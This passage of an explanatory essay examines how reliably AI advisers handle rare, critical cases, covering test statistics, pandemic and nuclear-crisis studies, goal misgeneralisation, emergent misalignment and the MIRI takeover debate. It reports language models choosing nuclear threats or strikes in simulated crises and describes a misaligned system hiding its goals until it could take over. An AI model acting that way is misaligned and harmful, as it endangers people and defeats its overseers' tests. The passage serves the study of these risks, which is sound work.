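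A fall to only 40% corresponds to a slope of about 0.17. The pessimistic argument therefore holds only if general progress improves performance on critical cases far less than it did on ImageNetV2. That is possible, because the ImageNetV2 pictures came from the same website as the originals, and a change of hospital can destroy the pattern, as it did with the tumour slides. Nobody has plotted such a line for pandemics or military crises, and there have been too few of either to do so.

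AI can also improve very quickly on unfamiliar tasks, as it did on the ARC-AGI-3 games in 2026. But a player can explore those games without doing any harm, which isn't possible in many critical situations.

### Too few cases to test

If critical cases are rare, how would a developer know that a system handles them well? Suppose a system fails in a fraction $p$ of critical cases. The chance that it passes $n$ independent trials without a failure is

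$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

This chance drops to 5% when $pn$ is about 3. So if a system has no failures in $n$ trials, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The system must pass 300 critical cases without a mistake to show that its failure rate is below 1%. If one case in 10,000 is critical, that takes about three million ordinary encounters. A single failure raises the number of critical cases needed to about 470.

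Confirming an improvement is just as slow. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate on critical cases from 50% to 40%, a developer needs about 390 critical cases for each version of the system, or nearly four million encounters per version. The developer may release several newer versions before it has collected that many. Waymo faces a form of this problem when it pools crash data from different versions of its software.

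Testers can save time by staging critical cases, though some, such as a pandemic, can't be staged. A robotaxi company could build 300 different lane closures on a test track. The bound would then apply only to closures like the ones its staff thought of, and the closures that cause trouble may be of other kinds.

### Which rare cases are favourable?

The optimistic view is that a capable adviser can find the right answer without relying on similar examples. It can simulate the effects of each option, search through far more options than a committee could, and check its own reasoning. If lives depended on a chess game, for example, anyone would consult a computer, even from a position that had never occurred before.

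This works better when the adviser gets feedback and can try more than once, because it can then discover that it is wrong and use what it learns. If answers can be checked, it can generate thousands of ideas and discard the bad ones. All of this requires time. If similar cases have happened elsewhere, the situation may be new to the people in it but not to the adviser.

| Situation | Feedback | Repeated tries | Checkable answer | Time | Similar cases elsewhere |
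|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New puzzle game | After every move | Many, all harmless | Yes | No deadline | Few, by design |
| Open mathematical problem | From a proof checker | Thousands | Yes | No deadline | Many related proofs |
| Record heat in a town | Within days | None for that day | Only afterwards | Days | Often |
| Unusual freeway closure | Within seconds, perhaps too late | Dangerous | Partly | Seconds | Many |
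| New pandemic | Weeks late | Some | Partly | Days or weeks | Some |
| Novel arms crisis | Ambiguous | Very few | Rarely | Hours or days | Few |

The major AI successes of 2026 are in the top two rows. They show that a model won't necessarily fail just because a case is new, but they are weak evidence about the cases in the bottom row, which lack nearly everything that helped the models succeed.

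Feedback may also determine which kinds of advice AI learns to give well first. One view is that AI will give good advice on gaining power before it does so on what to value, or on how to build institutions with good values. An attempt to gain power visibly succeeds or fails, whereas a person may take decades to regret a choice of values. On this view, advice about unprecedented situations will be among the last to become reliable. There could then be a dangerous period when AI is speeding up events but people still have to make the most unusual decisions largely without its help.

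Without feedback, people also can't easily tell whether an AI adviser is better than they are, so they may not use its advice even when it's good.

### A pandemic decision

A government facing a new disease gets feedback, although hospital admissions and deaths occur weeks after the infections that cause them. It can revise its policy and watch what happens in countries that chose differently. Laboratories can test a vaccine, and earlier epidemics provide partial precedents.

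In the first weeks of an epidemic, there may be too little data for any adviser to predict the peak, because early case counts can fit epidemics with very different peaks. A more capable model can't determine the peak from those counts either, but it could recognise what information is missing and recommend measuring how long patients stay infectious.

Knowledge built into a model can make up for some of the missing data. *SL-BiLEM* (2026) describes an epidemic model that combines known mechanisms of transmission with learned changes in people's behaviour. Its developers tested it on outbreaks on a cruise ship, in a school and across a school district. Its error grew by 53% on out-of-distribution data, while the error of purely neural models grew by 1,142%. As with the shortest-path networks, the learned parts had less to extrapolate because the design already included some of the rules.

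*EpiWorld* (Memon, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes an adviser that simulates policies before recommending one. A language model proposes a measure for each region within fixed public-health rules, such as the official priority order for vaccines. A second, learned model predicts how the epidemic would develop under that measure. The language model uses the prediction to revise its proposal, and the system stores lessons from each simulated outcome for later decisions. Using past data on COVID-19 and influenza, the researchers found that the system reduced hospital admissions by about 16% on average across six language models, and by 59% in the best case.

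Those admissions are simulated. Nobody can observe how many people would have gone to hospital under a policy that no government tried, so the gains are only as trustworthy as the learned simulator. A search for the best policy can also choose one that looks good only because the simulator is wrong, and a search for the most extreme hurricane has the same problem. The simulator was also trained on diseases with plenty of records, which a new disease would not have.

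A perfect simulator could estimate how many hospital admissions school closures would prevent, but people would still have to judge how much lost schooling is worth accepting to prevent them.

### A novel arms crisis

Suppose two nuclear powers confront each other over a weapon that nobody has used before. If one side makes a threat and the other backs down, the threat may not be the reason, because the other side may have been about to back down anyway. Experimenting to find out which threats work could start a war if an experiment failed. Historians still disagree about what leaders should have done in past crises, so training data can't include agreed answers.

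In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) studied how language models respond to such choices. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers varied which country the model advised and how they described the danger. They ran every version five times on eight models. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose among five options, from no escalation to using nuclear weapons.

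A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of them, it chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. The researchers shuffled the options each time and used a setting that makes answers partly random, so some variation was to be expected. But an official who asked once would see only one answer and might take it for a settled judgement.

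Consistent models weren't necessarily restrained. Google's Gemini gave the same answer every time for 72% of prompts, more than any other model, but it also chose to use nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers. The benchmark also can't be used to tell which model gave the best advice. The models chose a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, which could be a bias or could reflect real differences in the countries' strategies.

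Time pressure can change a model's behaviour too. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Against the other models, Claude Sonnet 4 won every game without a deadline but only a third of those with one. GPT-5.2 went from winning none without a deadline to winning 75% with one. One model that seemed passive in open-ended games became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it would otherwise have lost at the deadline. Someone who had tested it only without deadlines would have badly underestimated its willingness to use them.

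No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw in any of the games, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence. The games are few, the models are well behind those of late 2026, and playing a leader who is trying to win is different from advising one. But newer models don't remove the basic difficulty that a developer would need to know which answers were better before training a model to handle such crises better.

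AI can still help with the parts of the crisis that resemble the easier rows of the table. It could check whether a radar track is physically possible for a missile, or find an error in a translated message. Several nuclear scares began with mistakes of this kind, and an AI that caught one would be valuable even if it could not give good advice about what to do next.

### How well do people do?

An AI adviser that is often wrong in a crisis may still be better than a human one, because people also do worse in unprecedented situations. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts, mainly statisticians, modellers, doctors and epidemiologists, to predict the course of the pandemic up to the end of the year (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 2021). The median forecast was 30,000 deaths in the UK, but the official count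 was 75,346.

The experts also gave ranges that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the right answer. Depending on the question, only 36% to 57% of those ranges did. Members of the public did much worse. Their median forecast was 20,000 deaths, and only 8% to 20% of their ranges contained the right answer. The experts were volunteers from social media rather than the government's own advisers, who may have done better. Like language models, the experts were overconfident when faced with hard, unfamiliar questions.

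Neither people nor models have consistently been better at forecasting epidemics. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* summarises three earlier studies in which people tended to predict cases of flu or COVID-19 better than models did. In the two COVID-19 studies, however, combined model forecasts of deaths were more accurate than combined human forecasts. This is probably because deaths follow cases after a fairly regular delay, which a model can learn, while future cases depend on how people behave.

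Human judgement can also be available when models are not. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) combined experts' forecasts from 13 surveys between February and May 2020, when data were sparse and there were few published predictions from computational models. A general-purpose language model could now be available just as early, so this advantage may be shrinking.

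Familiarity matters even to well-trained people such as airline pilots. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) reports that pilots in several fatal crashes did not apply skills they had learned in training. Pilots usually practise emergencies in a standard, predictable form, and skills learned that way can be brittle. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, warns that a startled pilot may abandon a well-learned procedure for the first thing that comes to mind. Less predictable, more varied simulator training helps pilots handle surprises, much as more varied data helps a neural network.

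Human advisers do have one advantage as a group, which is that a dozen people with different backgrounds will make different mistakes and may correct one another. If a dozen governments consult the same model, they may all receive the same bad advice at the same time, just as one closure misled a series of robotaxis. That is a reason to consult several different models, though models trained on similar data may still share errors.

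### A capable system with the wrong goal

The critical errors discussed so far have been failures of ability. A system can also remain competent in a new situation but pursue the wrong goal, which is called goal misgeneralisation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes this from goal misspecification, in which developers reward the wrong thing. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward can be correct, but the system still learns to pursue something else that earned the same reward in training.

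Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations. Besides the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin, they trained an agent in mazes with keys and locked chests. The agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although it had no use for the extra ones.

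The agent was still as good at moving through a maze. Nothing in its training had distinguished the goal of collecting keys from the goal of opening chests, just as nothing in the pictures of stars and moons distinguished shape from position. In another maze, the researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Neither choice is wrong in itself, because the training data didn't establish whether colour or shape mattered.

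Greater ability can make this problem worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a system that plans by predicting the results of its actions and scoring them. Better predictions make an incompetent system safer, but if the scoring is wrong, they help the system reach the wrong goal more efficiently. In the harm calculation, the error rate might then stay the same while each critical error did more harm.

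More varied training can help a great deal. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues greatly improved the goal that the agent learned by placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels. But they knew to vary the coin's position, whereas developers of a general-purpose model have to guess which of its apparent goals will differ from the intended one in a situation that hasn't happened yet.

Later research found a related problem in language models called emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow material, such as harmful advice, makes a model behave badly on a wide range of subjects. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares it with goal misgeneralisation. To study how far the bad behaviour spreads, *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measured how similar a model's internal activity was on test prompts and on the fine-tuning data,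 before any fine-tuning. In all twelve settings, prompts that were less similar to the fine-tuning data by this measure led to less bad behaviour afterwards.

It is reassuring that bad traits, like other learned behaviour, weaken as inputs become less like the training data. The worry is that if good traits weaken in the same way, a model trained to be honest and careful in ordinary conversations might be less so in a rare situation unlike any of them.

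### One chance or many small steps?

The most extreme version of the worry concerns superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at everything. *The Problem* sets out the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has studied AI risk for two decades. Developers now make AI systems behave well by letting them fail, correcting them and trying again. If a superintelligence with the wrong goals could kill everyone, developers could not correct it after its first serious failure, so they would have to succeed on what MIRI calls the "first critical try". MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments do not act aggressively.

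MIRI adds that tests in safe settings would not establish how an AI system would behave if it had a realistic chance of taking over. The system may behave differently simply because it has that chance. Similarly, an employer can't watch someone play a board game and learn from it whether that person would abuse great power, especially if the player knows it is a test.

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* replies to a book that makes the same case, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. According to the reply, developers can break a large shift into many small ones. They might first train a system that reliably follows instructions on research tasks that would take a person a year. They would then ask it to build and check a system that can be trusted with two-year tasks, and so on. This way, no system would have to oversee one vastly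 more capable than itself.

Many copies of a weaker system can work together to evaluate a stronger one. The weaker system can also give the stronger one problems whose answers it already knows, such as forecasts of past events. The reply concludes that the chance of an AI takeover could reasonably be anywhere from 10% to 90%.

One objection is that small risks multiply. If good behaviour has a 98% chance of surviving each step, it has only about a 50% chance of surviving 34 steps. This assumes that no later system can repair an earlier one's faults. If each system finds and fixes most of them, the chance of success need not keep falling. But a faulty system that does the checking may pass its faults on.

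*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, a critical response to the book, argues that AI will improve gradually and that people will see growing failures long before any failure could be fatal, so they will have many chances to get it right. Yudkowsky answers that gradual progress doesn't remove the gap between failures that people can learn from and failures that kill them. However slowly the systems improve, at some point developers must use lessons learned while failures were survivable to predict what will happen when they no longer are. Engineers have sometimes managed this with space probes, which they can't fully test on the ground. Yudkowsky and his co-author, Nate Soares, quoted in the discussion of that response, say that those engineers had strong predictive theories, which AI developers lack.

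Yudkowsky is right that there is a gap between testing and use, but it does harm only if it changes how the system behaves. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, for example. This gap is unusual because a capable system with the wrong goals would have a reason to behave well until it could achieve them. According to the critical response, this is unlikely because every generation of models would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks.

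The rule of three can't settle this disagreement because it applies only when the trials come from the same distribution as the cases that matter. If a system behaves well only while it has no chance of taking over, three million clean trials without that chance put no limit on how often it would fail when it had one.
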